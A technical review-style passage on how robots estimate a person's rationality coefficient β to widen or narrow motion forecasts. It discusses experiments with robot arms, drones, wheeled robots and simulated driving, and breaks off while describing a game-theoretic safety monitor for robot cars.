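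Twelve people guided the robot arm by hand as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table. When they were told to keep away from the laptop, the robot inferred the correct weighting and a high β from ten of the 12 demonstrations. The other two came too close to the laptop. The most probable β was 100 for the best single demonstration but about 1 for all 12 combined, in this case because the demonstrations were noisy. When the instruction was to keep the cup away from the person's body, which none of the three features describes, the robot gave its highest probabilities to low values of β under every weighting.

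Two further tests show how each conclusion can go wrong. In one, people again kept the cup away from their bodies but started from a different position, and some of their paths also happened to stay far from the laptop. From one of these paths, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. In the other test, people tried to keep the cup close to the table, which the robot did have a feature for. The engineers had defined this feature as the sum of distances along the whole path, so the best demonstration would lower the cup to the table at once. Most people lowered it gradually, and the robot interpreted a single demonstration as noisy. The apparent noise came at least as much from the feature's definition as from anyone's carelessness. With all 12 demonstrations, the robot did find the right weighting.

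The main experiment was about corrections, where a person pushes the arm while it is moving. The robot can't update a full joint belief fast enough for this, so it computes a single β from the wasted effort in the push, much as the robot that assists a person steering it does from the extra cost of her path:

β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

Here u is the push, u\* is the gentlest push that would have changed the robot's features by the same amount, k is the number of dimensions in a push, and λ sets how much effort matters. If someone pushes the cup straight down, β is high because this is an efficient way to bring the cup closer to the table. β is low if she twists the cup upright and it happens to move down a little, because most of her effort goes into the twist.

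Another 12 people then corrected the arm in four tasks. The robot had a feature for what they were correcting in only two of them. Each person worked with a robot that used a fixed β and with one that estimated β and learned less from pushes it could not explain. When the robot lacked the feature, estimating β brought its movements significantly closer to the ones participants were supposed to teach (p = 0.001). When it had the feature, Bobu and colleagues found no significant difference, though 12 participants are too few to show that estimating β does no harm. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the estimated β, but they did not rate the robot significantly better at completing the task.

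Before this experiment, Bobu and colleagues had to establish what counts as a low β. They collected corrections from a separate group of 12 people, telling each person what to correct, and recorded the values of β that known and unknown features produced. This in effect calibrated the robot's interpretation of β rather than any participant's rationality. They list the need for this calibration as a limitation.

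### Can a robot separate noise from missing features?

Bobu and colleagues also acknowledge that their method can't distinguish wrong features from a wrong model of human error. For example, a person may choose carefully 90% of the time and at random the other 10%. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes such a model as an alternative to changing β. In the three-action example, if her careful choices follow β = 10, she makes the least likely move, a step away from the goal, about 3.3% of the time. The single β that best fits her behaviour is about 2.4, and it predicts that step only 0.8% of the time. The robot therefore underestimates the step's probability by a factor of four, even when it has the correct goal.

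Giving the robot more features also makes the problem harder, because some combination of them is more likely to explain any one action. Bobu and colleagues expect the robot to need many varied examples, so that no single wrong explanation fits them all. *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans* (2022) adds that the robot may already have the right feature but have learned it badly, in which case it should ask for more data on that feature rather than look for a new one. The paper leaves the method for telling these cases apart to future work.

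*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) replaces the single β with one for each feature. If φᵢ is the value of feature i along a path and θᵢ is how much the person cares about it, the probability of the path is proportional to exp(Σ βᵢθᵢφᵢ). A low βᵢ means the person paid little attention to feature i while demonstrating the task. The robot looks for features whose values vary widely between demonstrations, since people tend to keep a feature steady when they attend to it.

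This narrows the problem to particular features, but the scale ambiguity remains for each one. Only the product of βᵢ and θᵢ affects the probability, and it is close to zero both when she doesn't care about the feature and when she cares but wasn't paying attention. Merker and colleagues therefore have the robot say which feature it is unsure about and ask for new demonstrations. They tested this with 12 people and a real robot arm. When the robot named the feature, the new demonstrations improved the learned reward by 0.021, on a scale where 1 is the full range of rewards among the test paths. The reward got worse by 0.018 when the robot asked without an explanation, and by 0.016 when it only showed what it had learned so far. The experimenters always supplied the correct feature, so the result supports naming the feature but doesn't test whether the robot could have identified it.

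Because further demonstrations take effort, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) has the robot offer two movements and ask which the person prefers. The robot discards what it inferred about the neglected features from the earlier demonstrations and chooses pairs of movements that differ in those features. In simulation, this method recovered 13% more reward after five questions than a standard method that relied on the demonstrations throughout. It also improved what the robot learned in a study with another 12 people, where the experimenters again supplied the correct diagnosis.

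Both methods can separate indifference from inattention, but only for features already on the robot's list. If nobody has listed wet floors, the robot will not ask about them. Both methods also need a willing participant, as a calibration session does.

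## From a lower coefficient to wider predictions

A robot uses its belief about β to estimate the probability of each action the person might take next. To cross a room, a drone must also predict where the person may be several seconds from now, so it converts the belief into a series of maps, one for each future moment, showing how likely she is to be at each spot on the floor. A lower β spreads the probability over more of the floor. This usually makes the drone more cautious, but the effect depends on how its planner uses the maps.

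### Projecting the motion forward

Fisac and colleagues divide the floor into cells and time into short steps. For a single value of β, the forecast starts with all the probability in the cell where the person is standing. The noisy-rational formula gives the chance of each action she could take there, and the motion model gives the cell each action leads to. Together they produce a probability for every cell one step ahead. The robot then treats each of those cells as a possible starting point and repeats the calculation:

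P(x′ at the next step; β) = Σ P(u | x; β) × P(x at this step; β)

The sum runs over every pair of a cell x and an action u that would bring her to cell x′. Once the robot has a series of maps for each candidate β, it averages these series, weighting each by its current belief in that β.

A change in the belief affects long-range predictions more than short-range ones. After one sideways step in the three-action example, the predicted chance that the next step goes toward the goal falls from 0.78 to 0.54. The chance that the next five steps all do so falls from 0.54 to 0.08.

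The robot has to compute a complete forecast for each β and then average the forecasts, rather than average at every step. Averaging at every step would treat the person as drawing a new β before each step. Before the sideways step, it would put the chance of five steps toward the goal at 0.776 to the fifth power, or 0.28, instead of 0.54. Averaging at the end also has a weakness, because it holds each β fixed for the whole forecast, while the filter's smoothing step assumes that β may change between observations. The forecast therefore understates the chance that someone who is walking predictably now will stop doing so within two seconds.

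The number of multiplications in a forecast is roughly the number of cells × actions × time steps × values of β. Suppose the robot divides the 3.66-metre-square room into about 1,370 cells, each 10 centimetres wide, and uses nine actions, 20 time steps and five values of β. The forecast then takes up to 1.2 million multiplications, and the robot repeats it whenever it updates its belief. Halving the width of the cells quadruples their number. For a car, the model also has to include the direction the car is pointing, and 36 possible directions would raise the total to 44 million. *Bridging Safety and Learning in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bajcsy's doctoral thesis (2022), reports that five values of β already work much better than one fixed value, but that the grid limits the method to simple models of motion. Lu and colleagues use sampled particles instead of a grid.

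### Allowing for the drone's own errors

The drone doesn't follow its planned path exactly. To plan quickly, Fisac and colleagues treat it as a point that can change its velocity instantly, but the real drone has to tilt before it can speed up or turn, and a draught can push it aside.

Fisac and colleagues allow for this with a method introduced in *FaSTrack* (Herbert, Chen and colleagues, 2017). Before the flight, the method computes the largest gap that can open between the planned and real positions, for any path the planner proposes and any wind within set limits. It also produces a controller that keeps the drone within that gap. For this drone, the result is a box around each planned position that is certain to contain the drone, as long as the assumptions about the wind and the drone's dynamics hold.

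Because the bound doesn't depend on the path, engineers can compute it once in advance and combine it with many different planners. A later paper on the method, *FaSTrack* (2021), demonstrates this in simulation with a car and two models of quadcopter, but leaves errors in the robot's sensors to future work. Computing the bound can also be very demanding, because the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of variables in the detailed model of the robot.

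The drone must not fly within a square 0.3 metres wide centred on the person, at any height. The planner enlarges this square by the dimensions of the error box. If the box measured 0.2 by 0.2 metres, the collision zone would measure 0.5 by 0.5 metres. For each point on a possible path, the planner adds up the probabilities of the person being at each location in the zone around that point when the drone would reach it. If the total is more than 1%, the planner rejects the point and every path that continues from it.

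For a single moment, this calculation is conservative because it counts every position from which the person could touch any part of the box, although the drone occupies only one place in it. It also relies on the forecast's probabilities being correct, which the error box does not ensure.

### The risk of a whole path

The 1% limit is meant to apply to the whole flight, but the planner checks one moment at a time. Calculating the exact probability for the flight would require considering complete walks, because where the person is at one moment affects where she can be next. The number of possible walks grows exponentially with the length of the forecast, so the robot can't check them all in real time.

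Treating the moments as independent would greatly overstate the risk. If the chance of a collision is 0.5% at each of 20 moments, this assumption gives about 9.5% for the path. Checking the same path at 200 moments would give 63%, even though the flight is unchanged.

Fisac and colleagues instead take the highest probability at any single moment as the risk of the whole path. A collision at that moment is one of the ways in which the path could lead to a collision, so the true risk can't be lower. It can be higher, up to the sum over all the moments:

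highest single-moment probability ≤ risk of the whole path ≤ sum of the single-moment probabilities

The planner's estimate is close to the truth if the person might cross the drone's path at only one place. At 1 metre per second, she takes about half a second to walk through a zone half a metre wide, and the collisions possible at successive moments are mostly the same collision. But suppose the drone passes ten spots, each on a different route she might take, with a 0.9% chance of meeting her at each. She can take only one route, so the chances add up to 9%, but the planner's estimate is still 0.9%, which is within the limit. Low values of β make this error more likely because they spread the forecast over many routes.

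Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate is optimistic, but reply that the drone replans continually and can abandon a path when the estimated risk rises. For this to work, the estimate has to rise while the drone still has time to move. If the person is walking straight at the drone, the drone needs about a second at 0.25 metres per second to move a quarter of a metre sideways and keep her out of the half-metre zone. Even if it also backs away from her, it has to start while she is at least a metre away.

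Bajcsy describes the estimate as "a tight lower bound of an upper bound", because the error box already makes the single-moment probabilities too high. The two errors work in opposite directions, but nothing ensures they cancel. In 2018, Fisac and colleagues wrote that their method guaranteed collision-free paths with arbitrarily high probability. Bajcsy is more cautious in her thesis, saying that the method can't provide a strong safety certificate. She adds that even a guarantee for the present plan would not ensure the robot could find another safe plan afterwards.

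### When a wider forecast permits more

The planner keeps the drone away from places where the person is likely to be. If the forecast spreads too widely, no single place is likely enough for the planner to avoid.

This can be illustrated with an idealised case. Suppose the person is equally likely to be anywhere in a disc around her present position, and the collision zone covers 0.25 square metres:

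| Radius of the disc | Area | Probability inside the zone | Result of the 1% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 3.1 m² | 8.0% | Rejected |
| 2 m | 12.6 m² | 2.0% | Rejected |
| 3 m | 28.3 m² | 0.9% | Accepted |
| 4 m | 50.3 m² | 0.5% | Accepted |

At 1 metre per second, she could reach the edge of a disc of 2-metre radius in two seconds and of 3-metre radius in three. When planning two seconds ahead, the planner would therefore keep the drone out of the entire smaller disc, but when planning three seconds ahead, it would let the drone fly anywhere in the larger one. If a more confident forecast placed her somewhere within a single square metre, a zone inside that area would have a probability of 25%, and the planner would avoid it.

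A real forecast at low β is less even than this, with more probability near where she started, because random steps partly cancel one another. A disc with a radius of 3 metres would also not fit in the drone's test room. If she were equally likely to be anywhere in that room, the zone would hold 1.9% of the probability and the drone would have nowhere to fly.

The effect doesn't require a perfectly even spread, however. Bajcsy observed something similar in the drone's forecasts when she compared the cells with a probability of at least 1% to the person's *forward reachable set*, which contains every place the person could get to in the time available. As the forecast extended further ahead, the reachable set grew, and those cells covered a smaller share of it. For any probability cutoff above zero, that share eventually approaches zero.

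Bajcsy suggests using this share to choose the probability limit and the time between plans. An engineer would check how much of the reachable set a low-confidence forecast places above the limit when the next plan is due. The closer this is to the whole set, the better the current plan protects against anything the person might do before the drone replans. A stricter limit helps but only postpones the problem. With a limit of 0.1%, the planner in the idealised case would start to accept the whole disc at a radius of about 9 metres.

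If the person is equally likely to be anywhere in a 3-metre disc, 0.9% is the correct risk for that moment, and a planner with a 1% limit is right to accept it. But the woman avoiding the coffee can produce the same low β as a random walker. She will pass the spill on one side or the other, and the chance of meeting her there may be far higher than 0.9%. Because the planner receives the same wide map in both cases, it still calculates 0.9% and accepts the risk.

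### Keeping every action that is likely enough

A robot could avoid this problem without modeling what the person wants by staying out of the entire forward reachable set, but that set soon fills a room. In one trial Bajcsy describes, a robot planning this way had to leave the test area.

In *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion*, Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues (2019) proposed a compromise that uses the model of the person only to rule out very unlikely actions. Their method keeps every action whose probability is at least a threshold δ, treats these actions as equally possible, and computes every place the person could reach by taking them. The robot then avoids all those places.

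In the three-action example with β = 1, a sideways step has a probability of 0.245. Four sideways steps in a row have a probability of about 0.4%, so a planner with a 1% limit could ignore the place they lead to. With δ at 0.2, the set-based method includes that place because each step's probability is above δ. The place stays in the set no matter how many other places the person could reach.

The method has to track the person's position and the robot's belief together, as the time-to-learn calculation does, because each action would change that belief. Suppose she may be heading for a goal on the left or one on the right. If she first steps to the left, another step to the left becomes more likely. Ignoring this would amount to assuming that she could choose a new goal at every step. At the end, the method keeps only the positions.

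This protects the robot when the model's probabilities are wrong, as long as the model still separates likely actions from unlikely ones. Specifically, every action that the real person would take with probability at least δ must also have probability at least δ under the robot's belief. The predicted set then contains every place the person can reach through such actions. The robot is not protected in this way if the model wrongly rules out an action, such as suddenly turning back for a forgotten bag.

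Bansal and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a simulated person who walks to an unknown goal midway between two known ones. An ordinary Bayesian forecast, which produces a probability map, assumes that she is going to one of the known goals. It concentrates probability along the two routes, with less between them, and the robot using it hit her. The set-based method included the space between the routes in its prediction, and the robot avoided her. The researchers model her direction as a bell curve around the direction of each goal, with a standard deviation of 45 degrees. If the goals lie 45 degrees to either side and the robot considers them equally likely, straight ahead is still the most probable direction for her next step.

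### Choosing the threshold

With δ at zero, the predicted set is the full forward reachable set. Raising δ makes it smaller. For the three actions and three values of β used earlier, these are the actions that remain:

| δ | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | All three | All three | Toward the goal |
| 0.2 | All three | Toward the goal, sideways | Toward the goal |
| 0.4 | None | Toward the goal | Toward the goal |

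With a threshold δ of 0.2, the prediction widens as intended when β falls, but with a threshold of 0.4 it eventually contains no actions, because a nearly random person has no single action with a probability that high. The same can happen with walking directions. Someone equally likely to walk in any direction has a probability density of 0.16 per radian, so even a threshold of 0.2, one of those that Bansal and colleagues illustrate, would rule out every direction. An engineer using this method with a changing β would have to set δ low enough to keep the directions of a random walker, or switch to the full reachable set when no action passes the threshold.

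A high threshold can also leave a mistaken belief uncorrected. Suppose the two goals are 90 degrees apart and the robot is 80% sure the person is heading for the left-hand one. Under the bell-curve model, walking directly toward the right-hand goal has a density of about 0.16. A threshold of 0.1 keeps this action in the forecast, and observing it once would reduce the belief in the left-hand goal to 35%, making further steps to the right more likely. A threshold of 0.2 excludes the action. Bansal and colleagues found that with high thresholds, both the predicted positions and the predicted beliefs shifted toward the goal the robot already favoured.

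### Tests of the set-based method

Bajcsy's thesis includes a 2020 successor to this work, *A Robust Control Framework for Human Motion Prediction*, with more systematic tests on simulated walkers. The tests used a threshold of 0.02 and counted a forecast as accurate if it contained all of the walker's actual positions up to the end of the forecast. They also measured how much of the full reachable set each forecast covered.

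In one test, the walkers headed for a known goal with five levels of randomness, from perfectly direct to completely random. The set-based forecasts were highly accurate at every level. They covered about 45% of the full reachable set, roughly twice as much as the Bayesian forecasts. In two further tests, with seven unknown goals and seven unknown obstacles, the Bayesian forecasts became less accurate as the walkers departed further from the model, while the set-based forecasts remained more accurate.

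A forecast that covers twice the area will contain more of the walker's positions even if it is no better aimed. The comparison would be more informative if the Bayesian forecasts had covered the same area. The Bayesian forecasts also used a fixed standard deviation of 45 degrees and updated only the belief about the goal. This is similar to fixing β, so the tests don't show that the set-based method is safer than estimating β online. Bajcsy leaves combining the two methods to future work. In simulated driving, Nakamura and Bansal have linked the size of reachable sets to model confidence.

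The researchers also tested the successor in a physical trial, in which a person walked between two known goals near a TurtleBot 2, a small wheeled robot. The robot collided with the person when it used the Bayesian forecast, but changed course early and reached its goal when it used the set-based one. This shows that the method can run on a real robot, but the researchers chose the situation because the Bayesian forecast handles it badly.

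Tracking the belief limits how many possibilities the set-based method can consider, because each additional one adds a dimension to the calculation. Two possible goals add one dimension to the two for the person's position. Ten values of β would add nine, which is far too many to compute on a grid.

The computation grows only linearly with the length of the forecast, though, even if the person may change her goal on the way. The Bayesian forecast in the comparison went through every possible sequence of goals (2,048 for two goals and 11 steps) and became impractical beyond 1.8 seconds. A Bayesian forecast can instead carry forward a joint probability of her position and current goal, so that its computation also grows linearly with the number of steps. The same approach would let β change during the drone's forecast, as the filter already assumes it can.

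## Experiments with walking people

In 2018, Fisac and colleagues tested their method on recordings of real people. Sixteen people walked through a room while infrared cameras tracked them. This produced 48 recordings, 16 for each of three settings:

| Setting | What the person did | What the robot's model lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Complete model | Walked straight to a goal | Nothing |
| Unseen spill | Walked to the same goal around a coffee spill | The spill |
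| Unknown goal | Walked to two goals and then back to the start | The start as a possible goal |

In the third setting, the person walked in a triangle. The first two legs fit the robot's model, but the third led back to the start, which the model did not include as a goal.

The researchers replayed each of the 48 recordings while a simulated quadcopter flew to a fixed destination in the same space. They repeated this with three versions of the drone, for a total of 144 flights. One version inferred β during the flight, one kept β at 0.05 and one kept it at 10. All three used the same planner, with the same allowance for the drone's own errors and the same 1% limit on the estimated chance of collision. They also faced the same walks, so any difference between them comes from the forecasts.

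For each flight, the researchers recorded the smallest horizontal distance between the drone and the person, as a rough measure of safety. They also recorded how long the drone took to arrive. They compared travel times on the same recording by subtracting each fixed-β drone's time from that of the drone that inferred β.

### Results in each setting

| Setting | Smallest distance with inferred β | Travel time with inferred β |
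|---|---|---|
| Complete model | Similar to both fixed values | Similar to both fixed values |
| Unseen spill | Greater than with either fixed value | Shorter than with either fixed value |
| Unknown goal | Similar to both fixed values | Several seconds shorter than with either fixed value |

With a complete model, the predictions of the drone that inferred β started out uncertain but soon became confident, because people walked directly to the goal. The initial uncertainty had little effect on the drone's performance. Fisac and colleagues had expected the drone with β fixed at 0.05 to be safe but slow here, but it was about as fast as the others. It made no needless detours, although this setting was the best opportunity to show that permanently low confidence in a good model causes them.

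Inferring β had the clearest advantage in the spill scenario. The drone that inferred β "almost always maintains a safe distance", while both versions with a fixed β came closer to the person. It also arrived sooner, so it did not keep the extra distance simply by waiting for people to leave.

In the third setting, inferring β saved time without bringing the drone closer to people. At its top speed of 0.25 metres per second, the drone needs about 15 seconds to fly between opposite walls, so a saving of several seconds is large. Fisac and colleagues don't say why the versions with a fixed β were slower. Possibly the drone with β fixed at 10 kept predicting that the person would turn back toward a known goal, and so avoided floor she was not going to use.

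The paper presents the results as box plots, which show the median, the middle half of the flights and a 95% confidence interval for the mean. The text gives no average distances or times and does not define a safe distance, so it is hard to tell how much safer the drone became or how many of the 16 flights past the spill still came too close.

### Why the drone with low β came closer

A β of 0.05 is meant to represent distrust of the model, and Fisac and colleagues say a drone with this setting deviates widely to accommodate the person. Yet around the spill it came closer to people than the drone that inferred β did. They don't explain this, so the explanation here is an inference from how the forecast and planner work.

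With β at 0.05, the forecast is almost a random walk, in which many of the steps cancel out. A person who walks at 1 metre per second and picks a new random direction every half second is typically about 1 metre from where she started after two seconds. If she picks a new direction every tenth of a second, the typical distance is only 0.45 metres. A person walking to a goal covers 2 metres in the same time.

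The low-β forecast therefore puts most of the probability near the person's current position and very little on the floor she is about to cross. In the half-second example, a half-metre-wide collision zone centred 2 metres ahead of her would hold only about 0.1% of the probability. That is a tenth of the planner's limit, so the drone could fly into her path. It would swerve only once she was close, and at 0.25 metres per second it could not move far before she reached it.

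The longer journal version of the work, *Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance* (Fridovich-Keil, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), fits this explanation. When a pedestrian turned to avoid a spill, the drone with low β suddenly went far off its straight path, while the one that inferred β made only a minor correction. At the moment of the turn, about six seconds into the walk, the forecast with inferred β became wider but still extended toward the known goal, unlike the one with β fixed at 0.05. The drone that inferred β could therefore allow for the detour without losing the information about where the person was heading.

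This explanation is incomplete, because people also walked steadily toward a goal in the first setting, where the drone with low β kept about as far from them as the other drones did. The detour around the spill may have brought people nearer the drone's route, so the same forecast error mattered more. The researchers could check this by replaying the recordings and logging the probability each forecast assigned to the person's next positions.

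### What else could explain the advantage

Fisac and colleagues chose the two fixed values, β = 0.05 and β = 10, to represent opposite extremes and show how each one fails. The comparison doesn't include a moderate fixed value, such as β = 1, which might have performed nearly as well as inference on these walks.

The experiments also lack a comparison with a drone that uses the same ten or so candidate values of β but never updates its belief, averaging their forecasts with equal weights throughout the flight. Its forecast would combine wide and narrow predictions, so it would allow for a detour while still favouring the known goal. If this drone did as well around the spill, updating the belief would add little. The published results can't show whether the benefit comes from updating or just from averaging over several values of β.

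The recorded people also could not react to the simulated drone and kept walking even when it moved into their way. Real people would probably have slowed down or stepped aside, so the smallest distances may be shorter than in a real encounter. But the replays also could not include cases where someone trying to avoid the drone steps into its new path.

Replaying the walks makes the estimate of β easier to interpret. When β fell near the spill, the person could not have been making way for the drone, so the spill is the likely cause. In a shared room, the robot would have to account for both explanations.

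The measurements were also better than most robots could obtain. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that a more realistic system would need other sensors, such as lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Larger measurement errors could lower β even for someone walking directly to a known goal.

### Flights with real people

The researchers also flew a real Crazyflie 2.0, a small quadcopter, around a person. The 2020 journal version adds an analysis comparing the forecasts with every place a person could reach, and describes a hardware demonstration in more detail. In the encounter at the spill, a drone with β fixed at 20 kept predicting that the pedestrian would walk straight to her goal. The account calls the result a collision in one place and a near-collision in another. When the drone inferred β instead, it avoided her even though she turned unexpectedly. The method worked in flight,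 but a single encounter can't show how often it would prevent a collision.

In *A Scalable Framework For Real-Time Multi-Robot, Multi-Human Collision Avoidance*, Bajcsy, Herbert and colleagues (2018) tested two drones in the same space as two people. They did not model how people affect one another, because the number of possible interactions grows very quickly with the size of the group. Their robots instead predicted each person's movement separately, as if that person were walking alone. The researchers expected that when two people did affect each other, their movements would fit this model poorly, so β would fall and the forecasts would widen enough to cover the effects of the unmodelled interaction.

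To combine the separate forecasts, the planner assumes that the people move independently. If p₁ and p₂ are the chances of hitting each person at a given moment, then:

chance of hitting at least one person = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

For example, if each chance is 0.6%, the combined chance is about 1.2%. A planner with a 1% limit would reject this position, even though it would accept the risk from either person alone.

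The drones also had to avoid each other, so the researchers gave them a fixed order of priority. The first drone planned a path around the people and sent it to the second, which treated that path, enlarged by the first drone's error box, as another moving obstacle. Each drone replanned every 50 to 300 milliseconds.

Two volunteers walked to different places in the laboratory and had to step around each other on the way. As they did, the forecasts became wider and the drones gave the volunteers more room. One drone waited until a volunteer had passed. Once the volunteers had moved apart, the forecasts narrowed again and both drones finished their flights.

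The researchers had predicted this result, which shows that β can change in response to an interaction that the model leaves out. But they did not repeat the encounter with a fixed β, so it is unclear whether the drones would have been too close without the wider forecasts. Two people trying to pass each other don't move independently. If one steps left, the other is more likely to step to her own left too, and separate forecasts don't include that information even when they are wider.

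For a larger test, Bajcsy and colleagues simulated five robots and ten pedestrians in an area of 25 by 20 metres on the Berkeley campus. The simulation pulled each pedestrian toward a goal and pushed her away from other pedestrians and the robots. The robots' model included the goals but not the pushes. Bajcsy and colleagues write that these interactions led to higher estimates of β, but under their formula a less certain forecast requires a lower β. All five robots reached their goals, in 98 seconds in total, partly because the pedestrians moved out of their way.

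In the simulation, predicting one person's movements two seconds ahead took 0.15 seconds on average. Predicting the movements of ten people one after another would take 1.5 seconds, or three quarters of the forecast period. A computer can make these predictions in parallel, but even 0.15 seconds is a long delay for a robot that moves much faster than the drone.

### Making the forecasts faster

The grid is one reason for the delay. On the project's web page, Fisac and colleagues named sampling as a possible alternative. Lu and colleagues used sampling in their 2026 system, which replaces the full calculation with 8,192 imaginary copies of the person, called *particles*.

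All the particles start at the person's present position. The robot draws a value of β and a goal for each particle from its current belief, so more probable pairs appear more often. Each particle keeps its β and goal for the whole forecast. At each step, the robot moves every particle by choosing its action at random, with probabilities given by the noisy-rational formula for that particle's β and goal. To get the map for a future moment, the robot counts the particles in each part of the room and smooths the counts to remove gaps.

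The probabilities are approximate because they depend on random draws. If the person has a 1% chance of being in some area, about 82 of the 8,192 particles should end up there. That number typically varies by about nine between forecasts, so the estimate is usually between 0.9% and 1.1%. A missing goal or obstacle can cause much larger errors.

The particles don't affect one another, so a graphics processor can move them all at the same time. Lu and colleagues measured the time for one person with five values of β, ten goals and 96 possible actions. They also tested the effect of compiling the program, which translates it into instructions optimised for the hardware:

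| Hardware and program | Two-step forecast | Ten-step forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor, not compiled | 0.130 s | 2.493 s |
| Ordinary processor, compiled | 0.050 s | 0.229 s |
| Graphics processor, not compiled | 2.826 s | 3.253 s |
| Graphics processor, compiled | 0.007 s | 0.008 s |

Each ten-step forecast takes 0.008 seconds, so the robot can make about 125 a second. Lu and colleagues report a 300-fold speed-up, which compares the compiled program on the graphics processor with the uncompiled one on the ordinary processor. When both processors run the compiled program, the graphics processor is about 29 times as fast, which is the better measure of its contribution. Without compilation, the graphics processor was the slowest option. The measurements leave out compilation time, but the robot needs to compile the program only once.

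To illustrate why these delays matter, Lu and colleagues give the example of a person and a robot moving toward each other, the person at 1.42 metres per second and the robot at 1 metre per second. The distance between them shrinks by 0.24 metres in a tenth of a second. Compiled code on an ordinary processor took longer than that to forecast more than four steps.

### Trials with up to five people

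Lu and colleagues then tested the method on a Quanser QBot, a wheeled robot, in a room measuring 9.6 by 5.4 metres. The robot visited a series of fixed places while people walked to randomly assigned goals. It was given the possible goals but not which one each person was heading for. A fixed camera in the room tracked people 30 times a second, and the robot predicted their movements three seconds ahead in half-second steps.

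The experiments used two planners. One searched for a complete path to the robot's next destination ten times a second. With five people and 21 possible goals, the system updated its forecasts 11 times a second, and the robot moved at 0.7 metres per second on average. If the planner could not find a collision-free path within a tenth of a second, the robot continued along its previous one. This keeps the robot moving, but the latest forecast may show that the previous path is dangerous.

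The other planner tried many small random changes to the robot's next movements, favoured those that scored best and replanned 30 times a second. With two people and eight possible goals, the system made 45 forecasts a second, and the robot reached 1.1 metres per second, more than four times the 2018 drone's top speed in any one direction. In one recorded encounter, a person left a goal and at first seemed equally likely to be heading for either of two others. The robot adjusted its path slightly, then largely kept to it once she turned toward one of them.

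When the robot moved among several people, the forecasts covered most of the free floor and the robot became too cautious. Estimating β did not solve this problem, so Lu and colleagues had to add their own assumption about how people behave. When the camera detected that someone was stationary, the robot assigned almost no probability to her moving off at high speed. This rule frees a lot of floor, but if she does set off quickly, the forecast will be wrong until the camera detects that she is moving. The researchers also reset the robot's belief about each person whenever she left a goal.

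The robot combines its forecasts in a way that allows more risk than the earlier system did. For each spot, it keeps only the highest probability that any one person in the room will be there. Suppose two people each have a 6% chance of being at the same spot. The combined map shows 6%, whereas the formula that Bajcsy and colleagues used gives 11.6%. This can affect the robot's path, because Lu and colleagues' planner adds a large penalty only when the estimated chance of collision is at least 10%. The 2018 drone used a limit of 1%.

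The robot also had near misses with people. Lu and colleagues attribute them to "tracking inaccuracies and model mismatches", but don't say what was tracked badly or which model was wrong. They suggest addressing them with methods such as FaSTrack. Because FaSTrack allows for a robot straying from its planned path, they may mean errors in the robot's own movement. They found that some forecasts had people walking through obstacles, and that people often changed their movements in response to the robot, an effect the model doesn't include.

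If any of the near misses came from errors in the model of people, a lower β should have helped to prevent them. Perhaps β was still high at the time because the belief was changing too slowly, or perhaps β had already fallen and the forecast had spread out so much that no place reached the 10% limit. Lu and colleagues don't report the estimates of β, the number of near misses or any trials with β fixed, so their results don't show whether either happened.

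## Experiments in simulated driving

Two drivers approaching the same stretch of road usually have to adjust to each other. If a robot car starts to merge into a roundabout, a driver already in it might brake to let the car in or speed up to pass first. The models used for the drone treat each person as if she were alone. A robot car using one can't predict that another driver will make room for it, so it may wait at the entrance far longer than a human driver would. Roboticists call this the "frozen robot" problem.

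Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models*, gave the car a model in which drivers influence each other and used β to detect when that model stops working. The estimate of β adjusts a *safety monitor*, which takes over from the car's planner only when a collision could become unavoidable. Their simulations used computer programs in place of human drivers.

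### Leaders and followers

Their model is a *Stackelberg game*, in which a leader acts first and a follower responds. A human follower takes the robot's plan as given and chooses a good response. A human leader chooses her manoeuvre on the assumption that the robot will respond as well as it can. In both roles she is noisily rational:

- Follower: P(manoeuvre) ∝ exp(β × her reward, given the robot's plan)
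- Leader: P(manoeuvre) ∝ exp(β × her reward, given the robot's best response to that manoeuvre)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The driver's reward combines speed, comfort, staying in her lane, progress toward her destination and avoiding collisions. The researchers learned the weights of these features from recorded traffic.

Suppose the robot plans to merge in front of her, and she can either slow down or keep her speed. Slowing down costs her 1 point. As a follower, she treats the merge as settled, so keeping her speed would bring the cars dangerously close and cost 3 points. As a leader, she expects the robot to wait, so keeping her speed costs nothing. With these invented values, the chance that she slows down is:

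| β | Follower | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55% | 48% |
| 1 | 88% | 27% |
| 20 | Almost 100% | 0.0000002% |

The robot doesn't know her role or her β, so it keeps a joint belief over both. Tian and colleagues used the three values of β in the table, giving six pairs of role and β. If the robot starts with equal belief in all six and sees her slow down twice, its belief that she is a follower rises from 50% to 87%. If she slows down once and then keeps her speed, its belief in β = 20 falls almost to zero and its belief in β = 0.1 rises to 62%. At β = 0.1 the two roles lead to nearly the same behaviour, so the robot no longer relies on her to act in either role.

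Each observation is a two-second stretch of driving, which the robot compares with a finite set of smooth acceleration and steering profiles. If the robot updates its estimate more often than every two seconds, these stretches overlap, and it counts the same braking as evidence more than once. The estimate also never resets, so the robot could be slow to respond when a driver stops cooperating after a long cooperative approach.

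### From likely manoeuvres to a safety monitor

The robot averages the six forecasts, weighted by the probability it assigns to each pair, and discards every manoeuvre with a probability of 0.1% or less. It then takes the highest and lowest acceleration and the sharpest turn in each direction from the remaining manoeuvres, and uses them as limits on the driver's predicted actions.

The robot uses the limits to select a *backward reachable tube*, the set of positions, headings and speeds of the two cars from which the driver could cause a collision within two seconds, however well the robot responds. Both versions of the calculation treat her as an opponent trying to hit the robot. The worst-case version, called the full tube, allows her any control her car is physically capable of, while the Bayesian version allows only those within the limits.

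For example, suppose she is directly behind the robot, both cars are travelling at the same speed and the robot can accelerate at 2 metres per second squared. If she can accelerate at 5, she can close 6 metres in two seconds, so the full tube contains every gap of up to 6 metres. If the model rules out any acceleration above 2.5, she can close only 1 metre, and the robot can safely merge into a much smaller gap.

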